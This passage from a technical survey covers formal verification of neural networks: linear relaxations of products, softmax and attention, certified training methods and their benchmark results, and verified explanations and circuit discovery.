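The distance between each plane and the product equals the left side of the plane's starting inequality. If x has only one possible value, as with a constant weight, then lx = ux and one factor in every row is zero, so all four planes equal the product.

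The maximum of the two lower planes is the tightest convex lower bound on xy over the box. Each plane equals xy at three corners of the box, and the two triangles formed by these corners cover the box. A convex function that is at most xy at the corners of one triangle is also at most the corresponding plane throughout that triangle. By the same argument, the minimum of the two upper planes is the tightest concave upper bound.

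The gap between xy and the better lower plane is largest at the centre of the box, where it equals a quarter of the box's area. If a weight lies within 0.1 of 2 and multiplies a value in [−1, 1], the area is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the gap is at most 0.1. Halving both ranges cuts the largest gap to a quarter of its size, so verifiers can also split the inputs of products to tighten the bounds.

### Choosing between the planes

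A backward pass can use only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each product. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the candidate lower planes for xy are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. The first falls to −3 at x = y = 1, and the second falls to −3 at x = y = −1. If xy is the program's output, either plane therefore gives a lower bound of −3, while interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of −1.

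Both planes lie below xy, so any weighted average of them does too. The equal average is the constant −1, which is the interval bound. For every box, some weighted average recovers the interval bound. This is because the maximum of the two planes is lowest at a corner, where it equals the product, and by linear programming duality a single weighted average has the same minimum.

The equal average is not always the best choice. The function xy + x + y equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1, so its minimum on the same box is −1. In the backward pass, x and y each start with a coefficient of 1 from their direct paths to the output. Replacing xy by −x − y − 1 cancels both coefficients and leaves the constant −1, which is the exact minimum. Replacing xy by the average plane leaves x + y − 1, whose minimum is −3. The best mixture depends on the rest of the graph, as does the best slope for a ReLU.

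### A value times itself

If a program computes x·x with x in [−1, 1], setting y = x turns the planes into −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Both equal −1 at x = 0, as does any mixture of them, so the best lower bound they give is −1, although the true minimum is 0. The relaxation treats the two inputs as independent, which means the planes must also be valid at points such as x = 1, y = −1, where the product is −1.

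Writing the square as a single operation avoids this problem, because x² is convex and its tangent at 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0. The problem is harder to avoid in attention, where a word's query and key are different linear functions of the same vector. The word's score with itself is a sum of products whose factors both depend on that vector.

### Dot products and whole matrices

Each entry of a matrix product Z = XY is a sum of scalar products, Zᵢⱼ = Σₕ XᵢₕYₕⱼ, so adding the planes that bound each scalar product gives a linear bound on the entry. For Transformers, Shi and colleagues always use the plane from (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0 as the lower bound and the plane from (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0 as the upper bound. They judge a relaxation by the volume between its planes and the product. All choices of plane are equally good by that measure, because the volume is a quarter of the squared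 area of the input rectangle for every plane in the table and for every average of two planes on the same side.

With this fixed choice, the backward rule for a whole matrix product needs only ordinary matrix operations. Let A hold the coefficients of the entries of Z in the lower bound on one output, and split it into its positive part A⁺ and negative part A⁻ as before. L_X holds the lower limits of X, and L_Y and U_Y hold the lower and upper limits of Y.

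| Destination | Contribution to the lower bound |
|---|---|
| coefficients of X | A⁺L_Yᵀ + A⁻U_Yᵀ |
| coefficients of Y | L_XᵀA |
| constant | minus the sum of all entries of A⁺ ∘ (L_X L_Y) + A⁻ ∘ (L_X U_Y) |

The symbol ∘ means entrywise multiplication. The coefficients of Y do not need to be split by sign, since both planes multiply y by lx. For 1 × 1 matrices with both factors in [−1, 1] and A = 1, the rule again gives −x − y − 1.

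A library that chooses a separate mixture for each scalar product needs many more parameters. In an attention head with 32 words and 64-dimensional queries, the scores involve 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 scalar products, and each needs one mixing weight for its lower plane and one for its upper plane.

### Division

The quotient x/y equals x · (1/y), so a library can bound it as a reciprocal followed by a product. The reciprocal is convex on a positive range, so a chord bounds it from above and tangents bound it from below. The range of y must exclude zero, and a loose lower bound on y can make the reciprocal's range very wide.

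Linear bounds can be tighter than interval bounds on a quotient because they preserve how the numerator and denominator depend on the same input. For example, x/x always equals 1, but interval arithmetic bounds it by [0.5, 2] when x is in [1, 2]. To compute linear bounds, let r = 1/x, which lies in [0.5, 1]. The chord gives r ≤ 1.5 − 0.5x, and the tangent at √2 gives r ≥ 1.414 − 0.5x. One lower plane for the product x · r is 0.5x + r − 0.5. Substituting the tangent cancels x and leaves 0.914. The two upper planes are x + r − 1 and 0.5x + 2r − 1. After substituting the chord, each has a maximum of 1.5, but their average is the constant 1.25, so the final bounds are [0.914, 1.25].

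### Softmax

Softmax turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Shi and colleagues bound softmax as a sequence of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. Each step is sound, but the numerator also appears in the denominator, and interval arithmetic treats the two as independent. With two scores in [−1, 1], the numerator lies in [0.37, 2.72] and the sum in [0.74, 5.44], so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3.69 on a weight whose true maximum is 0.881.

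Dividing through by the numerator gives an equivalent form without the product:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁))

Interval bounds computed from this form never exceed 1, and they are exact when the scores vary independently. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same form and derives curved bounds on softmax, convex below and concave above. One pair comes from bounding the exponentials and the reciprocal. Another starts from the logarithm of p₁, which is minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and is concave in the scores. Since p₁ is the exponential of this logarithm, replacing that exponential with a chord gives a concave upper bound on p₁.

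A backward pass needs linear bounds, and a tangent plane to a convex lower bound is still a lower bound. Wei and colleagues therefore linearise once, after composing all the steps, whereas the earlier method linearises at every step and accumulates the errors. The table gives the values of their formulas for two scores whose difference lies in [−2, 2], at the midpoint, where the true weight is 0.5.

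| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants from the ranges of the scores | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear bounds at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponentials and reciprocal, linearised once | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm, linearised once | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The step-by-step upper bound is looser than the constant at this point. Wei and colleagues also found it at least ten times looser than the constant in some of their simulations.

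The table shows the percentage of inputs certified when CROWN uses these bounds on image classifiers with attention layers, tested on 500 handwritten digits, and on a Transformer that classifies movie reviews. The method in the last column subtracts the score that is probably largest from all scores before bounding the exponentials.

| Network and perturbation | Every step | Exponentials and reciprocal | Logarithm | Logarithm, shifted |
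|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium digit classifier, 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium digit classifier, 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Large digit classifier, 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Review classifier, 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

A better softmax bound often decided whether a proof succeeded on the digit classifiers, but it mattered little on the reviews. The three new bounds complement each other. Across the nine digit experiments, the shifted version certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and combining it with the other methods raised this to 2,628. According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), auto_LiRPA 0.8.0 treats softmax as one operation by default and uses the bounds of Wei and colleagues.

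A softmax at the end of a classifier usually needs no relaxation. It preserves the order of the scores, so a proof about the predicted class doesn't need to include it. It matters only if the property being verified concerns the probabilities themselves.

### Certifying Transformers with fixed planes

Shi and colleagues measured how large a change to one word's embedding, called the radius, their method could certify. They trained small Transformers with one to three layers from scratch and removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which rescales each word's vector, because the bounds were tighter without it. To get an upper limit on the radius, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changed the label. The table gives average radii in the ℓ2 norm over ten test sentences per model.

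| Data set and layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label | Linear bounds as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

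The IBP radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred to more than a thousand with each layer. The radius from linear bounds shrinks much more slowly, but on Yelp it has fallen to 7% of the upper limit by the third layer. This share may exaggerate how loose the bounds are, because a point between words could change the label at a smaller distance than any real word does.

Shi and colleagues' forward pass through attention saves time with almost no loss in certified radius. On smaller Yelp models, a fully backward computation certified an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds, while combining the forward pass with backward computation certified 0.946 in 26 seconds. Forward mode alone took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599. In a fully backward pass, the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sentence length, because every output position depends on every input position.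 In the combined method, it grows linearly. They did not try large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

### Mixing the planes

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use all four planes. Their method, BuFFeT, writes the better of two lower planes L₁ and L₂ with a ReLU:

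max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line αt gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, the weighted average from the earlier example. The upper planes work the same way. Setting α = 0 gives the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues, and the slope-tuning methods for ReLU apply without change.

BuFFeT has two versions. The rule-based version finds the range of L₂ − L₁ and picks α = 0 or α = 1 by the area rule for ReLU. The published formula computes this range from the limits of the two factors, which always gives −w to w, where w is the area of the box. The two areas are then equal, so the rule doesn't favour either value of α. Any consistent gain would have to come from tighter ranges or from the way the code breaks ties. The optimising version tunes every α by gradient descent on the final margin and stops when the margin becomes positive.

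Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the method of Shi and colleagues on eight Transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers and two versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model. For each of 1,400 tasks, they searched for the certified radius, the largest ℓ1 change to one word that each method could certify. On one-layer models, the gains were small or absent. On six-layer models, the radius grew by a factor of up to 1.8 with the rule and up to 3.6 with optimisation. On TinyBERT, the best gain was a factor of about 2.7. Typical gains were smaller. Optimisation did worse than the fixed planes on only one task.

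The rule-based version took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the fixed planes. Optimisation took 33 to 97 times as long, which on the six-layer SST model meant 974 seconds instead of 11. Part of this time is probably avoidable. Liu and colleagues started from random values of α, and in one example the margin took about 600 steps to exceed the one from the fixed planes. Starting from the fixed planes would guarantee a margin at least as good as theirs from the first step.

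These radii can be hard to interpret for text. Liu and colleagues point out that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few or no other words. A certificate for the ball covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside it.

### Why attention is hard to certify

Ataei studies the problem of maximizing a linear function of a single attention head's output when the head's weights are fixed, and shows which versions of this problem are easy.

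Softmax by itself is easy to handle when the scores vary independently within known ranges and the head uses the softmax weights to average fixed numbers v₁, …, vₙ. When this average is at its maximum, every number above it has its highest score and every number below it has its lowest, so after sorting the numbers, there are only n + 1 combinations of scores to try.

Deciding whether an attention head's output can reach a given threshold becomes NP-hard when the query and a key vary together in boxes, even with only two tokens (vectors that stand for words or parts of words). The proof uses a score of the form u·Qu′, where u and u′ are the perturbations of the query token and the key token and Q is a matrix. The score is linear in u for a fixed u′ and vice versa, so it reaches its maximum at corners of the two boxes. When Q is built from the edges of a graph, finding the best corners solves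 the maximum cut problem, which asks for the division of the graph's nodes into two groups that separates the most edges. The head's output increases with the score, so a method that could decide whether the output reaches the threshold would also solve this NP-hard problem.

Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the output's range for such heads when the score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2.

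If the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary, the exact worst case is computable. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its contribution to the output before weighting. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so one can maximise the terms separately and then search for the λ at which their sum is zero. This took a median of 0.13 seconds per head on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 heads. When words can be replaced by listed synonyms, one can also find the exact maximum for one head by repeating this computation for each candidate query word. But in deeper layers, the tokens mix information from several words, so they no longer vary independently.

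### A relaxation of the whole head

For a varying query, Ataei relaxes all the products in a head together. The method collects the token perturbations and attention weights into one vector ξ and introduces a matrix Y that stands for all the products ξξᵀ. The scores and the output are then linear in ξ and Y. The condition Y = ξξᵀ is not convex, so the method relaxes it by requiring the matrix

[ 1 ξᵀ ; ξ Y ]

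to be positive semidefinite. For a single variable this means Y ≥ x², which gives the exact lower bound of 0 for x·x that the McCormick planes miss. Additional constraints bound the exponential inside the softmax exactly from below and by a chord from above. A solver for such convex problems then produces the bound. Because solvers return approximate answers, Ataei converts the result into a value that holds even if the solver stopped early.

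The error of this relaxation shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, while the output changes in proportion to the radius, so the relative error approaches zero as the radius shrinks. A faster alternative bounds the attention weights and the values separately and gives as much weight as possible to the largest values. It can process a million keys in 1.4 seconds once the ranges are known, but its error shrinks only in proportion to the radius.

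Ataei compared the methods on all 144 heads and five short prompts, at a position that attends to five tokens. The perturbations were balls around the normalised vectors that each head reads, with each radius set as a fraction of the vector's length. The table shows the median gap between the bound and the worst case found, as a multiple of the output's true range.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Separate weights and values | Whole head |
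|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.0039 |
| fixed | 0.01 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| varying | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| varying | 0.005 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| varying | 0.01 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

The whole-head relaxation was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 test cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a varying query and a radius of 1%, the CROWN gap was more than twice the output's full range of variation, and even the simple separate bound was tighter than CROWN's. IBP gave gaps between 5.7 and 19, too loose to be useful in any case.

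The whole-head relaxation is slower, taking a median of 10 seconds per case with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.2 to 0.7 for α-CROWN. The median rose to 115 seconds with nine tokens in view and 382 seconds with thirteen. Ataei describes a smaller relaxation whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but did not measure how much accuracy it loses. The GPT-2 experiments cover only balls, whereas the hardness proof is for boxes. The complexity of the problem for balls remains open when a head has more than two tokens or its values vary.

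### What is lost by relaxing one operation at a time

Running α-CROWN for more iterations does not close the gap. On one prompt, Ataei varied the number of iterations from 20 to 500, and the median ratio of α-CROWN's gap to the whole-head gap changed by less than 0.1%.

The example with x and y in [−1, 1] shows why. The product equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any plane above it is at least 1 at those points and also at the centre, halfway between them. The product is 0 there, so every such plane has an error of at least 1. A query and key in GPT-2 small have 64 coordinates each, so their dot product is a sum of 64 products. If the query and key each range over a ball of radius 1, every coordinate ranges over [−1, 1], and the errors at the centre add up to at least 64. The true maximum of the dot product is 1, because both vectors have length at most 1. The bound is loose because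 it handles each product separately and ignores the ball's limit on the total change across coordinates.

Ataei proves a general version of this for the part of a function left after subtracting its linear approximation at the unperturbed input. Relaxing one operation at a time gives at least the sum of the operations' separate maxima, whereas the true value is a single joint maximum. This extends the convex relaxation barrier described earlier to operations such as products. Layer normalisation is an extreme example. In GPT-2 small, it computes the variance of a token's 768 coordinates, and relaxing each square separately overestimates the variance by a factor of 767 for a ball around a token whose coordinates are all equal.

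To measure the effect in a trained model, Ataei took what remains of a GPT-2 block (attention followed by a small feed-forward network) after subtracting its linear approximation, and measured it along the direction to which a head in the next block is most sensitive. The predicted looseness of one-at-a-time relaxation had a median of 140 over 132 test cases and ranged from 33 to 722. At the smaller radii, the bound CROWN computed was 1.26 to 2.34 times the value on which this prediction is based. Most of the predicted excess came from the feed-forward network's activation function and the products of attention weights and values. The whole-head relaxation covers only one head at a time, so it doesn't address these block-level losses.

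## Training through the bounds and other research uses

A bound can be loose because of the relaxations or because of the network itself. Certified training addresses the second cause by adjusting the network's weights until simple bounds are tight enough to prove the property. The same approach can train controllers if a condition on the system's motion replaces the classification loss.

### A loss that covers the whole perturbation set

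Let gᵢ(x) be the margin by which the correct class outscores class i on input x. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is

L(x) = ln Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ(x))

The sum runs over all classes, and the correct class contributes exp(0) = 1. The loss falls whenever a margin grows, so replacing every margin with a sound lower bound gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. If this upper bound is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, every margin is positive throughout the set, and the classification is provably correct there. The bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

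Adversarial training is the main alternative to training through the bounds. It uses projected gradient descent to search for an input with a high loss and trains on it, but the loss at that input is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. De Palma (2026) writes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the resulting networks resist the attacks used in training, but that verifiers can't certify them in reasonable time.

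### Loss fusion

A backward pass that bounds all the margins needs one row of coefficients per class. Xu and colleagues reduce this to a single row with loss fusion, which makes the loss part of the graph. The output node is the sum S(x) = Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ(x)), and the library computes an upper bound on it. The logarithm of that bound is an upper bound on the loss, because the logarithm is an increasing function. A lower bound on S would be useless here, since the worst case could lie far above it. (The main text of their paper calls this quantity a lower bound, but the proof in the appendix correctly uses an upper bound.)

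Fusion can also tighten the result. Suppose the correct class beats its two rivals by 1 + x and 1 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately limits the loss to ln(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.10. But the margins are never both 0 for the same x. With fusion, the library bounds

S(x) = 1 + exp(−1 − x) + exp(−1 + x)

Both exponents lie in [−2, 0], where the chord of the exponential is 0.432t + 1. Adding the two chords cancels x and leaves 1.135. The loss is therefore at most ln 2.135 = 0.76, which is its exact maximum.

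Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never loosens the bound if the versions with and without it use the same ranges for the margins. In practice the ranges differ, because fusion makes the margins inner nodes and gets their ranges from intervals, whereas the version without fusion bounds them with a backward pass. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, left fusion out on CIFAR-10 because the networks were generally better without it. The main benefit of fusion is that it takes less computation. The table gives Xu and colleagues' measurements for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

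| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Multiple of ordinary training | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9 | 1 | 4.4 GB |
| IBP | 22.2 | 1.9 | 7.1 GB |
| Linear bounds with fusion | 33.4 | 2.8 | 10.3 GB |
| Linear bounds without fusion | 56.1 | 4.7 | 20.5 GB |

The saving grows with the number of classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200, the four GPUs could hold 600 images per batch with fusion and 12 without it. An epoch took 98 seconds with fusion and 4,344 without.

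### The 2020 results

The verified error of a network is the share of test images for which the method can't prove a correct classification over the whole perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its full range. Training with linear bounds instead of IBP lowered the seven-layer network's verified error from 69.56% to 66.62%, the best published at the time, and its error on unchanged images from 57.95% to 53.71%. DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt each improved by about two points over IBP, but none beat the simpler network.

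They were also the first to train networks with linear bounds on data sets with many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, with changes of up to 1/255, the best verified error was 84.14%, compared with 85.15% for IBP on the same network. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the best verified error was 91.27%.

These networks were trained with linear bounds only in the earlier epochs. On CIFAR-10, training began with 200 ordinary epochs. Over the next 800, the radius grew to its final value while the weight in the loss shifted from the linear bounds to IBP. The last 1,100 epochs used IBP alone, and Xu and colleagues computed the verified errors with IBP. The gain therefore came from training that produced networks with better interval bounds, since the final proof did not use tighter ones.

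Certified training made a larger difference on text. For the Transformer from earlier sections, training with linear bounds in the early epochs raised the share of sentences certified against up to six synonym replacements from 38.7% to 77.4%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.5%. Training with IBP alone gave a certified share of 76.6% and an accuracy of 78.4%. For the LSTM, the certified share rose from 0 to 76.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 79.4%.

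### Why looser bounds often train better

Among methods that train purely on bounds, the loosest relaxations have produced the best networks, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. De Palma attributes this to the looser relaxations' relative smoothness and continuity.

CROWN's usual rule for ReLU can make the training loss jump after a tiny change in a weight, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it. Suppose a ReLU's input t lies in [−1, u]. If u = 0.99, the rule picks the lower line 0, so the ReLU's lower bound is 0. If u = 1.01, it picks the line t, and the lower bound drops to −1. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases. Xu and colleagues mention the option of always using the line 0 in training, which removes the jump and ensures the relaxation is never looser than IBP's.

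Training with IBP also makes the network's interval bounds tight, as Gowal and colleagues found. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training on other bounds does not have this effect. For example, for two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box with radius r, IBP gives the output radius |W₂||W₁|r, while the exact radius is |W₂W₁|r. The two agree when all paths from an input to an output contribute with the same sign, so reducing the IBP bound penalises weights whose contributions cancel.

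This penalty also restricts what the network can compute, which lowers its accuracy on unchanged inputs. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the 2020 network above classified 46% of them correctly.

### Mixing bounds with attacks

Recent methods reduce this loss of accuracy by combining IBP with adversarial training. SABR, from 2023, first searches for a bad input, then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses a weighted average of two losses:

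α · (IBP bound on the loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input)

Setting α = 1 gives IBP training, and setting α = 0 gives adversarial training. Values in between usually balance accuracy and provability better.

These losses can be lower than the true worst case, so a low training loss does not prove the network robust, and a verifier has to certify the finished network. The share of images certified also depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list a published MTL-IBP network for changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, for which incomplete verification certified 51.35% of the test images and a complete verifier certified 63.24%.

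Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with the same procedure, using 300 training runs per method and setting. They certified the best networks with α,β-CROWN, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unchanged images, then certified accuracy, both in percent. For each method, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy among those they compare with earlier results. CROWN-IBP is the hybrid that uses intervals for the inner nodes and a backward pass for the output.

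| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

The newer methods are clearly better at small radii. Training with looser bounds does not always give better results, since CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than IBP, certifies five percentage points more at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods are within one point of each other, and repeated training runs varied by up to half a point. Certified accuracy at this radius has risen only from 33.4% in 2020 to about 35%, although accuracy on unchanged images has improved more.

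A better verifier would not help much at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues retrained an earlier IBP configuration and certified 33.6% of the test images with CROWN. Their attack failed on 36.9%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points. At 2/255, the corresponding figures for MTL-IBP were 50.1% and 68.8%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 18.7 points.

All these numbers are probably too optimistic, because the field usually tunes settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice so that others could compare results. When they tuned on a held-out part of the training set instead, the results were worse in every comparison at 2/255 and almost every one at 8/255.

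Some recent work tries to recover accuracy with a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. De Palma penalizes the difference between the two networks' features, the values that enter the last layer. IBP can bound this penalty over the whole perturbation set. If a feature of the new network lies in [l, u] and the teacher's value is t, the squared difference is at most the larger of (l − t)² and (u − t)². The new networks were far more certifiable than their teachers, and they balanced accuracy and robustness better than networks trained without the penalty.

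Melis and colleagues instead train the new network to give an attacked image the same output probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original. They prove that this gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Combined with the IBP loss, this method certified up to 5.4 percentage points more images than matching features did in the same setup. Certified networks are still less accurate on unchanged images than adversarially trained ones.

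### How far the loss can rise when the weights change

Because the libraries treat weights as nodes, they can also bound the loss when the data are fixed and the weights vary. Some researchers believe that networks generalise better if training ends in a flat region, where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. An upper bound on the loss over nearby weights can prove that a region is flat, which sampling those weights can only suggest.

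Xu and colleagues trained networks to minimise an upper bound on the loss over a ball around the current weights. Each network had three layers with 64, 64 and 10 neurons. The training data were 10% or 1% of two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing).

To compare the trained networks, they computed an upper bound on how much the loss could rise when the weights in each layer changed by 1% of the layer's norm. The ranges in the table cover both amounts of data and three batch sizes.

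| Data | Ordinary training | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.79 to 4.77 | 0.95 to 1.83 |
| Clothing | 6.43 to 9.60 | 1.79 to 2.52 |

A classifier that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of 2.3, so the bounds for ordinary training are too weak to be useful. They don't show that those networks sit in sharp regions, because the true rise in loss may be much smaller than the bound. Part of the difference between the columns may arise because training on a bound tightens it.

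Networks trained on the bound also tended to be more accurate on the test set, especially with very large batches. Xu and colleagues see this as some evidence that flatness helps, but they can't rule out that the improvement comes from side effects of the new objective. The experiment is also very small by current standards.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies the idea to changing a network after training. It uses IBP over a box of weights to compute an upper bound on the loss and a lower bound on the accuracy that hold for every network in the box. Any update that keeps the weights inside the box therefore keeps the loss and accuracy on the checked data within those bounds.

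### Pixels that fix a prediction

Linear bounds can also identify which parts of an input are enough to guarantee a prediction. This explains the prediction, and the explanation is more useful when it needs fewer parts. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) look for a set of pixels such that, if those pixels keep their values, no allowed change to the others can alter the predicted class.

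Two pixels may each be harmless alone but change the prediction together, so testing pixels one at a time is not enough. For each rival class, FAME uses CROWN to compute a linear function of the pixels that is an upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. The prediction is safe as long as this function stays below zero for every rival. Because the function is linear, the pixels' effects add up, and each pixel has a fixed worst-case contribution.

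Suppose there is one rival, the upper bound on the difference is −1 at the original image, and four pixels can raise it by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The first three can vary together because their total is 0.9, which is below the budget of 1. Adding the fourth would bring the total to 1.5, so it stays fixed. With many rivals, each has its own budget, and finding the largest set of free pixels is NP-hard. FAME therefore adds pixels greedily, choosing at each step the one that uses the smallest share of its tightest budget.

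The linear function must hold over the region in which the free pixels vary. A bound computed over changes to all pixels may be too loose to free any of them. FAME starts with regions in which only a limited number of pixels may change and frees some pixels. It then recomputes the bounds with those pixels free and repeats the process.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier on a CPU. They tested networks that classify handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.05, and traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.01. The table gives the average number of fixed pixels and the average time per image.

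| Network | VERIX+, pixels | FAME, pixels | VERIX+, seconds | FAME, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 225 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 122 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and found smaller sets on three. No pixel can be dropped from a VERIX+ set without losing the guarantee, but a different set may still be smaller. FAME's sets can contain unnecessary pixels, because CROWN's bounds may be too loose to show that they can be dropped. Running VERIX+ after FAME removed about nine more pixels on the convolutional digit network and raised the time to 33.8 seconds. FAME takes its bounds from DECOMON, an open-source library from Airbus, rather than auto_LiRPA.

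These explanations hold only for the allowed changes. A digit image has 784 pixels, and the sets above leave more than 500 of them free to change, but each by at most 0.05. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as erasing a stroke.

### Circuits inside networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A circuit is a subset of those parts, such as neurons or convolution filters, that seems to produce a behaviour by itself. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing the rest of the network and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. The outputs can match on every sample and still differ on nearby inputs.

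Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a ball. They build one graph that contains the full network and a copy with only the circuit active, both connected to the same input. The verifier then bounds the difference between their class scores over the ball. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and try removing one part at a time. They keep a removal only if the verifier proves that the difference stays within a chosen tolerance.

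A comparison search used sampled inputs in place of proofs. The models were small image classifiers and other vision networks of the kind used in verification competitions. The parts that could be removed were neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the other data sets, and removed parts output zero. The table shows averages over 100 circuits. Every circuit from the search with proofs met the tolerance throughout the region.

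| Data | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that meet the tolerance everywhere | Seconds, sampling | Seconds, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 180 |

One to three extra parts were enough to make a circuit reliable over the whole region, but the search took thousands of times longer.

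Setting removed parts to zero is also somewhat arbitrary, since the full network may never produce zeros there. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the removed parts take any values that the full network produces on a region of inputs. The graph then has two inputs, one for the circuit and one for the full network, which supplies the values of the removed parts. Of the circuits found by replacing removed parts with zeros, 38% to 58% met the tolerance for all these values, depending on the data set. Of those found using average values instead, 33% to 63% did. The search with proofs again succeeded every time and took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

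Removing one part at a time can miss smaller circuits. Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of three parts that compute a, b and b. The two copies of b cancel, so the output is always a. Removing either copy alone changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues describe conditions under which this can't happen, so that no group of parts can be dropped from the circuit the search finds. They also compute a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit, and some of the circuits the search found were that small.

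The main limitation is scale, because these are small vision models and every removal needs its own verification run. The bounds described in the last section for blocks of GPT-2 small are loose, which suggests that the same method would prove little about a language model without much tighter bounds.

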